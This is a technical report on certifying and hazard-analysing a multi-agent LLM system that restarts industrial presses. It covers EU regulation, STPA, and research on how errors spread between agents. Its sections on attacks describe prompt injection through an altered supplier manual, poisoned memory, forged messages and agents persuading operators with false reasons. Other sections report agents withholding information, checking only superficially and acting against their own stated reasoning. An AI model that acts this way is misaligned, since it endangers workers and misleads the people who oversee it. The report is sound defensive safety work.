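The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in its Annex I. Among the Annex III uses, notified bodies, which are outside assessors, currently have a role only for biometric systems.

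The Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements, to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover areas such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal concerning because AI increasingly performs safety functions once left to mechanical guards or human judgement. EUROGIP is less alarmed, saying that lawmakers moved the obligations without abolishing them, but it adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The criticism is stronger for a machine whose AI determines when it stops than for the plant, where the duty to prevent an unexpected start applies from January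 2027 regardless.

Another amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only automate work or improve performance don't qualify on that ground. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

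The plant's planning agent exists to automate repairs, so it passes the first test. The owner argues that it also passes the second, because a planning error endangers nobody as long as the gate blocks every unsafe restart. That argument would fail if the owner let agents bypass the gate during maintenance, and the planner could then legally count as a safety component.

The Omnibus also lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body under the Act may assess, and one is for "Agentic AI". A company with a high-risk agent in a medical device, for example, could use that code to check whether a notified body is designated to assess agents. The list has no code for machinery, so a notified body for the plant would have to be designated under the Machinery Regulation.

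The White House and Illinois have recently moved towards outside auditors for the companies that build the most advanced models, but not for orchestration products.

### Choosing for the plant

| Scheme | What the assessor approves | Tests of behaviour | Messages, memory and tools | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent, within a scope the applicant chooses | Adversarial prompts, repeated at least quarterly | Secure connections, separation of customers' data, authorisation and logging of tool calls | Auditors review controls annually |
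| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No set tests of the product | The organisation chooses its own controls | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance |
| Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | A named product | Whatever the chosen standard requires | For the gate, the tool calls it allows or blocks | The scheme decides |
| Notified body under the Machinery Regulation | A machine or safety component, or the maker's quality system | Checks against the safety requirements, by the chosen procedure | Safety functions and the protection of safety software | Type certificates carry an expiry date |

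The owner should begin with the law. A metal press that workers load by hand is in Part B if its moving parts can travel more than 6 mm at more than 30 mm per second. If a vendor sells the gate separately, it is probably in Part B too, as a "logic unit" that ensures a safety function. In both cases, the question is whether harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement.

Recognised standards may not fully cover the new requirements on AI and cyber-safety when the EU machinery regulation takes effect. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 existing standards and concern that many only partly cover these requirements. A new standard on protecting machine software against corruption was due in October 2026, but the Commission would still have to recognise it. A vendor planning to sell gates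 early in 2027 should therefore allow time and money for a notified body. For a single custom installation, the natural procedure is unit verification, in which the notified body examines that particular machine.

If press 4 is already in service, the owner may have no manufacturer's duties. But the owner would take on those duties for the modified press if connecting the agents counted as a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need significant new protection. Letting software request restarts could well qualify, so the owner should settle the question before connecting anything.

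Even if the law allows self-assessment, the owner should first pay for an independent product assessment of the gate and its sensors, because they prevent the injury. AIUC-1 would be a sensible second purchase. Its adversarial tests might reveal that a line in a supplier's manual can make the records agent wrongly report that the press is empty, and the owner could fix that before the gate had to guard against it. But passing all of a few thousand test prompts could not establish a rate of one unsafe restart in 4.4 million requests.

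ISO/IEC 42001 makes most sense for an owner who can't reliably control changes. An orchestration vendor whose customers only draft meeting notes could reasonably ignore the gate and start with AIUC-1, because those customers worry more about a leak of confidential data than about a moving press. If that vendor later offers the same product to the plant, the owner should ask for a safety manual and evidence for the gate, because an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't replace either.

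## Setting the boundary and listing the hazards

Whichever scheme the owner chooses, the owner and the assessor must agree in writing which system they are judging before they can list what could go wrong with it. Defining the system takes more care for a system of agents than for a press, because a supplier can replace a language model overnight without any visible change in the factory.

### What belongs inside the boundary

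*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, treats the models, their tool software, any sub-agents and the orchestrating software as one system. A certificate for the orchestrator's code alone would leave out most of that system.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) says the boundary should include the parts over which the designers have some control. The plant's owner can't change how a purchased model works internally but chooses which version runs and which tools it can call, so the model belongs inside the boundary. The owner has less control over the technicians' habits and records those as assumptions.

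| Item | Possible entry for the plant |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Version 3.2, with its routing rules and a limit of two retries |
| Models | Supplier and exact version of every model, including small ones that only summarise or translate |
| Prompts | The full instructions of each agent, with a version number |
| Agents | Diagnosis, planning, records and equipment; no agent may create another |
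| Tools | Every call an agent can make and what it can change |
| Memory stores | The maintenance log and the job notes, who can write to each, and how long entries last |
| Permitted uses | Restarting presses 1 to 6 after a jam, but not after a change of tooling |
| People and surroundings | Technicians always sign in, and the sensors work in dust |

Components that nobody calls agents are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the orchestrator uses a fifth, small model to shorten the maintenance log when it gets too long. The log records that Ana and Ben entered press 4 and that Ana signed out. The shortened version reads "technician signed out", which omits the fact that Ben is still inside the press. An assessor who tested only the four listed agents could find nothing wrong with any of them and miss this hazard.

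Leaving out a tool can be worse. The press maker's service software might let the diagnosis agent move the press one stroke for calibration. If nobody lists that tool, commands can reach the motor without passing through the action gate, and the argument that the gate blocks every unsafe restart fails. The assessor should therefore trace every connection back from the motor instead of relying on the owner's list of tools.

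A boundary can also be too wide. If it included the factory's email system, every update to the email software would count as a change to the certified system.

### Losses and hazards

Once the analysts have agreed on the boundary, they can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find how a system of machines, software and people could cause harm. STPA treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, and broken parts are only one way control can fail.

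The analysts begin by listing the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. For the plant, these might be injury to a person (L-1), damage to a machine (L-2) and lost production (L-3). The description of a loss should not include a cause such as "sensor failure", because that would narrow the search too early.

The analysts list the hazards next. In STPA, each hazard must lead to a listed loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The plant's main hazard is "a machine moves while a person is inside it", which leads to L-1. This wording is slightly broader than "a restart while a technician is inside" because it also covers somebody who climbs into a press that is already running. A false message from the records agent is a possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself, and the analysts look for causes later.

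The handbook recommends keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and describing them without the word "unsafe". An engineer who reads "The press restarts unsafely" can't tell what to prevent.

Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that no machine may move while a person is inside it. If a machine does start to move with somebody inside, a second constraint requires the system to detect this and stop the machine in time to prevent an injury. Neither constraint specifies a gate or a sensor, because choosing a solution at this stage could mean overlooking a better one.

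### Drawing who controls what

In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. In the plant, commands run from the operator through the orchestrator, the equipment agent and the gate to the press's own controller, which drives the motor. The sensors and the sign-in panel send feedback to the gate, and the agents send feedback to the orchestrator.

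Every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. The gate's process model consists of a few sensor and panel readings. The equipment agent's is mostly text that the orchestrator has passed to it, some of it written by other agents. If this model is wrong, a controller can issue a dangerous command even when it works exactly as designed.

Simply drawing the diagram can expose flaws. In the plant, it might show that the equipment agent gets no feedback on whether the press has started, so it may repeat the command after a delay. It might also show that the operator at a local panel can start the press while the agents are working on it, and that neither side can see the other's commands.

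An arrow in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone will use it correctly or obey what comes through it. STPA therefore suits language models, because analysts can assume that an agent may request anything its tools allow at any moment, without having to predict what it will do. It makes sense to begin with the tool calls because they form a finite list, whereas the messages between agents are open-ended prose.

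### Four ways a restart command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command could lead to a hazard. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types of hazardous control action: a command needed for safety is missing, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. The table applies these types to the restart of press 4.

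| Type | What could happen | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The press is empty but no restart comes. Nobody is hurt directly, but an impatient operator may start it by hand without the usual checks | The gate shows the operator which condition is blocking the restart, and manual starts need the same checks |
| Wrongly given | The restart comes while a technician is inside | The gate blocks the command unless every source shows that the press is empty |
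| Mistimed | The gate approves the restart, the command waits in a queue for two minutes, and a technician climbs in | Approval expires within seconds, and the gate checks again just before the press moves |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A test run stops with the ram (the heavy moving part) raised, and a technician reaches under it. Or a run meant to last one stroke continues as the technician reaches in | A run ends only with the ram secured, and opening the guard always stops the press |

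The first row depends on which machine the agents restart. If they also restarted the pump that cools a furnace, a missing command could itself injure someone. The last row applies because a restart begins a run that lasts for some time. It would not apply to an instantaneous command, such as one that writes a line in the log.

Only the second row describes the accident the owner had in mind from the start. A gate built for that accident alone might check the press correctly and still let through a two-minute-old command.

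### From unsafe commands to their causes

In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could occur. Wrong feedback, missing requirements, design errors and broken parts can all lead to an unsafe command. The analysts also look for cases in which a controller gives a safe command but the system doesn't carry it out. For example, the gate might correctly block a restart, but a relay with welded contacts could still let current through to the motor.

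In one scenario for the second row of the table, the sign-in panel signs everybody out at 22:00 so that forgotten sign-ins don't hold up the night shift. The presence sensor ignores anything that stays still, so that a toolbox doesn't trigger it. At 22:10 a technician is lying motionless under the ram, reading a gauge. Both sources show an empty press, so the gate allows the restart.

This scenario is worse than a mistake by an agent because it defeats the gate itself, which is following a specification that is wrong. The analysts would require that only the technician's own badge can end a sign-in, and would probably also require a sensor that can detect a person lying still. Engineers can also turn the scenario into a test case.

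### What a search through single parts would miss

Many engineers would instead start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the system's parts, how each could fail, and what each failure would do to the system. For the plant's relay, an entry might read "contacts weld together; the press can start without a command". They can add a known failure rate to each entry.

The motionless technician doesn't fit easily into such a list, because neither the panel nor the sensor has failed. An experienced analyst might still notice the problem, but the method doesn't direct them to it.

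Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs carried sensitive sensors to detect touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The handbook reports that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario they found and many others, and cost less. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed STPA and at least some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it. The basic argument is still convincing for an orchestrator, whose agents mostly affect one another through messages and shared memory.

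FMEA remains useful for the sensors, the panel and the relay. STPA does not produce failure rates, and the plant needs them to show that the hardware meets its target. The owner should therefore use STPA for the whole system and FMEA for the physical parts of the safety function.

Neither method can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but the analysts can compare their list with failures that others have recorded.

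### Checking the list against recorded failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful collection for this purpose, with 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. Measured failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the frameworks can't be ranked by these rates because they worked on different tasks.

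Six experts built the MAST classification by reading about 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a fixed list of failures and derived the categories from the traces. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On two frameworks not used to build MAST, human agreement was still 0.79.

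OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces because reading them by hand would have taken too long. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The published shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the failures found.

| Category | Share | Failure modes |
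|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
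| Checking the work | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Several entries suggest scenarios for the plant. An agent that repeats finished steps might request the same restart repeatedly, so the gate would have to act more often than its designers expected. An agent that acts against its own reasoning might write that press 4 is occupied and then request the restart anyway. A supervisor who read only the agent's reasoning would have no warning of the request.

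The failures in checking are the most worrying for the plant. Many checking agents looked only at superficial signs, such as whether a program compiled, even though their prompts asked for a thorough check. One chess program passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. In the plant, a planning agent asked to confirm that the press is empty might accept a sign-out in the log as sufficient evidence.

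Cemri and colleagues also found poor checking in many runs that succeeded, so a long record of completed jobs is weak evidence that the agents check properly. The planner could skip the check every day for months without consequences if the press happened to be empty each time.

### What the redesigns achieved

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. The first, built with the AG2 framework, attempted 200 mathematics problems in each of six repetitions. A clearer prompt with a verification section raised its accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4, and from 84.25% to 89% with GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o (88.8%), but with GPT-4 the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

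The second system, ChatDev, imitates a software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and programmer. At first it completed 8 of only 32 programming tasks (25%). New prompts that let only senior roles end a discussion raised this to 11 (34.4%). A second change, tested instead of the first, sent work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it, and ChatDev then completed 13 (40.6%). On a standard programming benchmark, the second change raised ChatDev's score from 89.6% to 91.5%.

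The results support the paper's argument that many failures come from the design of the system and not just from the model. They also show that redesign has limits, since the best version of ChatDev still failed 19 of 32 tasks. Newer models would surely do better than the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation that produced most of these traces.

### Why MAST's shares are not accident rates

The 13.2% for acting against stated reasoning is a share of the failures found, not of the actions taken, so it is not the chance that an agent will do this when it requests a restart. It also depends on which systems the researchers chose. Two program-writing frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, or 46%.

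MAST also defines failure as not achieving the task, which differs from causing harm. If the task was to have press 4 running by noon, a run that did so could count as a success even if it injured a technician. Withholding information makes up less than 1% of the failures, but in the plant it could mean not mentioning that a second person is inside. The analysts should therefore use MAST to find missing scenarios, but set the priorities themselves by the harm each scenario could cause.

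### Failures that only a group can have

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, approach the problem from the side of risk management. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, considers agents that all belong to one organisation, as in the plant. It warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and it describes six failure modes:

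- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's error spreads and grows as others build on it.
- **Communication failures:** agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in a loop.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models make the same mistake about the same input.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking independently.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
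- **Mixed motives:** each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the combined result is bad.

The third and fourth add most to what MAST provides. Suppose a technician writes "clear 4" in the log, meaning that somebody should clear out press 4. The records and diagnosis agents run on the same model, and both misread the note as "press 4 is clear". The planner then receives two matching reports that look independent but share a cause, which is a common-cause failure. With conformity bias, the diagnosis agent might discard a correct sensor reading because the other agents disagree. Researchers have measured how such errors spread between agents, which can help the analysts decide which links to examine first.

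Reid and colleagues recommend studying these failures in stages that gradually increase the potential harm. The plant's agents could first work with a simulated press. They could then receive real jobs while software recorded their restart requests without carrying them out, and later work on one real press under supervision. The researchers also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, because no single method is reliable enough alone.

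Their report deliberately omits ratings of how serious each failure would be, since this depends on the use, so the plant's analysts have to rate severity from their own list of losses. The report also deliberately concentrates on unreliable agents more than on deceptive ones. This limitation matters less for the gate, because analysts using STPA already assume that an agent may request a restart at any time, whatever the reason.

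### Adding attacks to the list

To cover attacks, the analysts can add new scenarios beneath the same table of commands. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, provides a checklist of ten risks for agents. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop it.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes several risks that involve false information. Hidden instructions can redirect an agent's goal, poisoned memory can change its behaviour long after the attack, and forged messages can mislead a whole group of agents. In the control structure, all three corrupt the information on which a controller acts.

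Other entries concern what an agent can do: misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and privileges, unexpected execution of code, and compromised components from suppliers. If an attacker stole the equipment agent's credentials, for example, a program outside the boundary could send restart requests. The remaining three are cascading failures, rogue agents that act against their instructions, and confident explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. The last risk would matter if the owner let an operator overrule the gate, because an agent could give the operator a convincing but false reason to do so.

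Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten risks. They name none for forged messages or cascading failures, the two that depend most on having several agents. The analysts should still include both risks, but the list of ten reflects expert judgement and doesn't show how often each attack happens.

NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is newer and more systematic. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced on 9 November that the draft focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments are open until 18 December, so the categories may still change. For generative AI, the previous edition covered supply-chain attacks, direct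 and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents, according to the OECD's summary.

The draft's headings help the analysts turn a vague worry into a scenario that engineers can test. In the case of the supplier's altered manual, the attack happens while the system is in use. The attacker wants the agents to treat an occupied press as empty. The attacker must be able to change one document that the records agent will read and know roughly what the agents do with it, but doesn't need access to the model or the factory's network. Many people at the supplier could meet those conditions, so the analysts should treat the manual as untrusted.

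## How errors spread through messages between agents

An agent may misread a log entry or read an altered manual, and the resulting false statement can pass through several agents before one of them requests a dangerous command. In experiments, agents often repeat such a statement even when they have the evidence to correct it. The usual techniques for safe communication don't prevent this, because they show that a message arrived intact and on time but not that it is true. An assessor should therefore require the software to check important claims against fresh evidence just before anyone acts on them.

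### How a claim gains credibility

Suppose a technician asks for the isolation of press 4, which means locking off its power so that it can't start, and then climbs in without waiting for the lock. The log entry reads "isolation requested". The error could grow in four steps:

1. The records agent misreads the entry and reports "isolation confirmed".
2. The planning agent writes "Press 4 is isolated, so test the start circuit next". Its readers see the conclusion but not the log entry.
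3. The diagnosis agent writes that the records and the plan both show the press to be isolated. It counts two sources, although the plan only repeated the report.
4. The equipment agent requests a start, which would be harmless if the press had no power.

Three agents now support a claim based on a single misreading. Only the action gate still protects the technician, because it reads the sensors and doesn't use the agents' messages.

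*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why doubt disappears as messages pass between agents. An agent that is almost undecided between two readings of a log still has to write down one of them, and the next agent can't tell whether that choice was nearly a tie or a certainty. Putting the answer in a data field makes this worse, because a completed field looks as if somebody has validated it. It is mainly a position paper, but it includes a test in which passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model tried.

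An agent can be misled by a false message even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, such as writing database queries and answering questions about a text. They gave the receiver the same evidence with and without another agent's message. The receivers could answer 2,667 items correctly from the evidence alone. When they also saw the message, they got 297 of these wrong (11%), and the error rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined closely, the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer.

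The researchers tried labelling the message as unverified, telling the receiver to prioritize the evidence, and letting it answer once before seeing the message, but none of these reliably protected the correct answers. Some receivers even cited the correct evidence in their written reasoning and then adopted the sender's conclusion. A prompt telling the equipment agent to trust the sensors over other agents would therefore be weak protection.

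Cutting off communication doesn't solve the problem either, because removing the sender's message when it was right lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on the tasks tested. Telling the receiver exactly where the error lay helped most. The tests used only two agents and short tasks with checkable answers, so the percentages may not carry over to a factory.

An agent that receives an error can repeat it or correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a third case, in which the receiver replaces a correct statement with a wrong one. An assessor who follows only false messages would miss these errors because they begin with the receiver.

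### A model of the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with mathematics similar to that used for epidemics. They follow one claim through a group of agents, round by round. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if it states the claim or relies on it in its output, but not if it mentions the claim to reject it.

The model uses five quantities:

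- sᵢ(t) is the adoption probability, the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- β is the passing rate, the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim gets a particular reader to adopt it in one round.
- δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round because it forgets it, corrects itself or receives an outside check.
- A is the graph of who reads whom, written as a table of ones and zeros. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes.
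- S(t) is the coverage, the average adoption probability across all the agents.

The adoption probability in the next round is then:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))]

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The rest is the chance that it had not, but now picks it up from at least one agent it reads. The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying together each of those agents' chances of failing to pass the claim on. If β is 0.3, an agent that reads one adopter has a 30% chance of adopting the claim in a round. If it reads three adopters, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

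While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the error grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures how strongly the links multiply an error that keeps circulating through them.

In the plant, the orchestrator is a hub that exchanges messages with four agents. It counts as a fifth member of the group because it relays or summarises what the others write. An error at the orchestrator can reach all four agents in one round, and all four can send it back in the next. The links multiply the error by four over two rounds, an average factor of two per round, so ρ = 2.

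If β = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the growth factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, so the error nearly doubles every two rounds. In the full equation, it levels off at a coverage of about 55%. If better checks raise δ to 0.7, the factor is 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the error dies out, although it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its size.

Even if errors eventually die out, a press may not be safe. If the records agent starts the error, the orchestrator adopts it in the first round with a probability of 0.3, and the equipment agent adopts it from the orchestrator in the second with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Raising δ does not change that figure, because the agents have already passed the claim on. Engineers can use the growth condition to compare designs, but not to show that a design meets a limit of one unsafe restart in 300 years.

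The condition is even less informative about a one-way chain. No agent's output returns to it, so ρ(A) = 0 and βρ(A) can never exceed δ. The error still travels down the chain, and with a passing rate of 0.92 per handover, a claim has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of getting through four handovers at the first attempt.

The model also simplifies by using the same β and δ for every agent and treating messages from different agents as independent influences. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

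### Measurements from six frameworks

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and counted the outputs that contained it. Each group exchanged messages for five rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Passing rate β | Recovery rate δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with two-way links | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
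| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values come from the paper's default equation, given above. In the chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents, even though the calculated growth factor of 0.995 would suggest a harmless error.

The recovery rates are very low partly because the test used a meaningless codeword, which contradicted nothing and so gave the agents no reason to reject it. But recovery rates were also no higher than 0.020 in logs of attacks that used meaningful false claims, although the model fitted those logs less closely.

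The researchers also tested six widely used frameworks with a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of them, every agent ended up using the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Including a reviewer in some of the groups did not reliably stop the spread. The test was severe because the notice was in the first agent's permanent instructions, which gave it more authority than a message from another agent.

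When the false claim arrived as an ordinary message, its effect depended heavily on its wording. A bare claim corrupted the final result in at most 12% of runs, except in one framework that reached 47% on rule-following tasks. With phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks but was 32–52% in CrewAI. "Isolation confirmed" has the same official tone, even when it comes from an honest mistake.

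Where the error entered also mattered. In two hub designs, an error that started with the orchestrator reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The model does not readily explain such a large gap, because it uses the same passing rate in both directions. Workers probably accept the orchestrator's statements much more readily than it accepts theirs. For the plant, this makes the orchestrator's summaries the first thing to examine, before any single agent's reports.

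### Screening the messages

Xie and colleagues then built software that screens messages between agents without changing which agents read each other's messages. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record passes, and one that contradicts it goes back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The software can mark any other claim as uncertain or look for outside evidence, depending on the setting. The sender gets a limited number of attempts to correct a rejected claim before the software leaves it out.

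The "speed" setting marks uncertain claims without verifying them, "balanced" also verifies those from influential agents, and "strict" verifies all of them. The averages below cover three frameworks and three ways of wording the attack. Tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, largely determine the cost.

| Defence | Runs with an uncorrupted result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
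|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

On average, screening kept the final result uncorrupted in at least 89% of runs, but individual cases were worse. On LangGraph, the speed setting protected only 58% of runs against claims worded as company policy. The strict setting protected 77% against claims worded as security warnings. Switching from speed to strict nearly triples token use and increases protection by five percentage points.

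Detecting false claims barely helped unless the software also blocked them. With detection on but blocking off, 3% of runs ended uncorrupted, compared with 2% with no defence. An owner who proposes a monitor that raises alerts but lets the messages through should therefore get little credit for it.

The measured benefit of better checks came from a lower passing rate, not from a higher recovery rate as in the worked example. On LangGraph, strict screening reduced the passing rate β from 0.42 to 0.04, while the recovery rate δ fell from 0.08 to zero. Since βρ(A) still slightly exceeded δ, the model predicts that the error would keep growing slowly in a longer job.

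Screening would help in the plant by reducing how often the gate has to block a restart. It can't replace the gate, since it failed in 6% of runs even at its best and uses a language model to judge the uncertain claims. It also depends on its record of confirmed claims, so if "isolation confirmed" got into that record by mistake, the software would approve every later repetition of the claim.

### When a coordinator or an extra link helps

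These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose figure for extra work caused by coordination failures was lower with a coordinator (4.4) than with peers (7.8). The figure was 5.1 for a hybrid of the two and 17.2 for independent agents whose outputs were simply joined at the end. In Xie and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a coordinator that adopted an error spread it to all the other agents.

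The difference comes from how the coordinator handles messages. In Kim and colleagues' central design, the coordinator cross-checks the workers' reasoning before combining their results. Systems in which a coordinator or peers did this kind of checking made 23% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 5% more. A coordinator can catch a worker's mistakes, but no higher-level agent checks the coordinator's. This fits the finding that errors starting with workers spread little in CrewAI and LangGraph.

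In Kim and colleagues' study, amplification did not significantly predict how well a system performed once the researchers had accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency and message volume. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the amplification figures of 4.4 and 17.2 as a ratio of risks.

Studies that put one or more faulty agents in a group also find that structure and checking help. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems, using models that are now old. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. In the best case, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered 96.4% of the errors.

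*ResMAS* (2026) found that groups with more agents and more links between them withstood random agent failures better. An extra link can carry corrections as well as errors, so its net effect depends on whether it carries independent information.

The clearest evidence on how errors spread between agents comes from *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used fault injection, or deliberately introducing errors to see whether a system contains them. The researchers dropped, delayed, replayed or altered messages in nearly 16,000 runs across 100 tasks. Under these faults, a chain of agents completed 3.3% of its tasks and a hierarchy 3.2%. A third design, which also sent the worker's evidence to the final decision-maker by a second route, completed 53%.

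The second route helped only when the fault occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. If the fault occurred earlier, both routes carried the same gap or error. The second route also did little to reduce failures that gave no immediate sign, which occurred in 17.6% of the chain's runs and 16.6% of runs with the second route. Changing the language model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% for adding the route.

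In the plant, a direct reading from the switch that locks off the press would help check the records agent's report, because the reading doesn't pass through that agent. A second copy of the report would add no evidence if both copies came from the same misreading.

Testing every combination of agents and faults would take too long. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combining the results along the links between agents to predict how errors would affect the whole system. This could help engineers choose which links to test first. It can't replace tests of the complete system, since some failures appear only when agents interact.

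### What the black channel catches

Safety engineers have dealt with unreliable communication for decades. In the "black channel" method, they add checks at both ends of the connection between two devices, so that the receiver can detect faults anywhere in between, and make no safety claim about the network itself. If a check fails, or no valid message arrives in time, the receiver goes to its safe state. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the third edition of IEC 61508 includes this method, which previously belonged to separate standards.

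| Added to each message | Fault it reveals | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | A lost, repeated or reordered message | Message 18 follows message 16 |
| Time stamp, with a time limit | A late or outdated message | A reading from 10:05 arrives at 10:25 |
| Checksum, a number calculated from the content | Accidental damage | "Not empty" arrives as "empty" |
| Sender identity | A message from the wrong source | A reading from press 3 reaches the check for press 4 |

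An ordinary checksum does not stop a forger, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. The sender also needs to attach a cryptographic signature, or a similar code made with a secret key, so that the receiver can detect messages from anyone who lacks the key.

The method suits the link between the presence sensors and the action gate very well, because a sensor sends a simple reading and engineers can estimate separately how often the sensor itself is wrong. It is also worth using between agents, but it can't show that a message is true, and neither can the authentication that AIUC-1 requires. If the records agent writes "isolation confirmed" by mistake, the message passes every check because the system has delivered exactly what the agent wrote.

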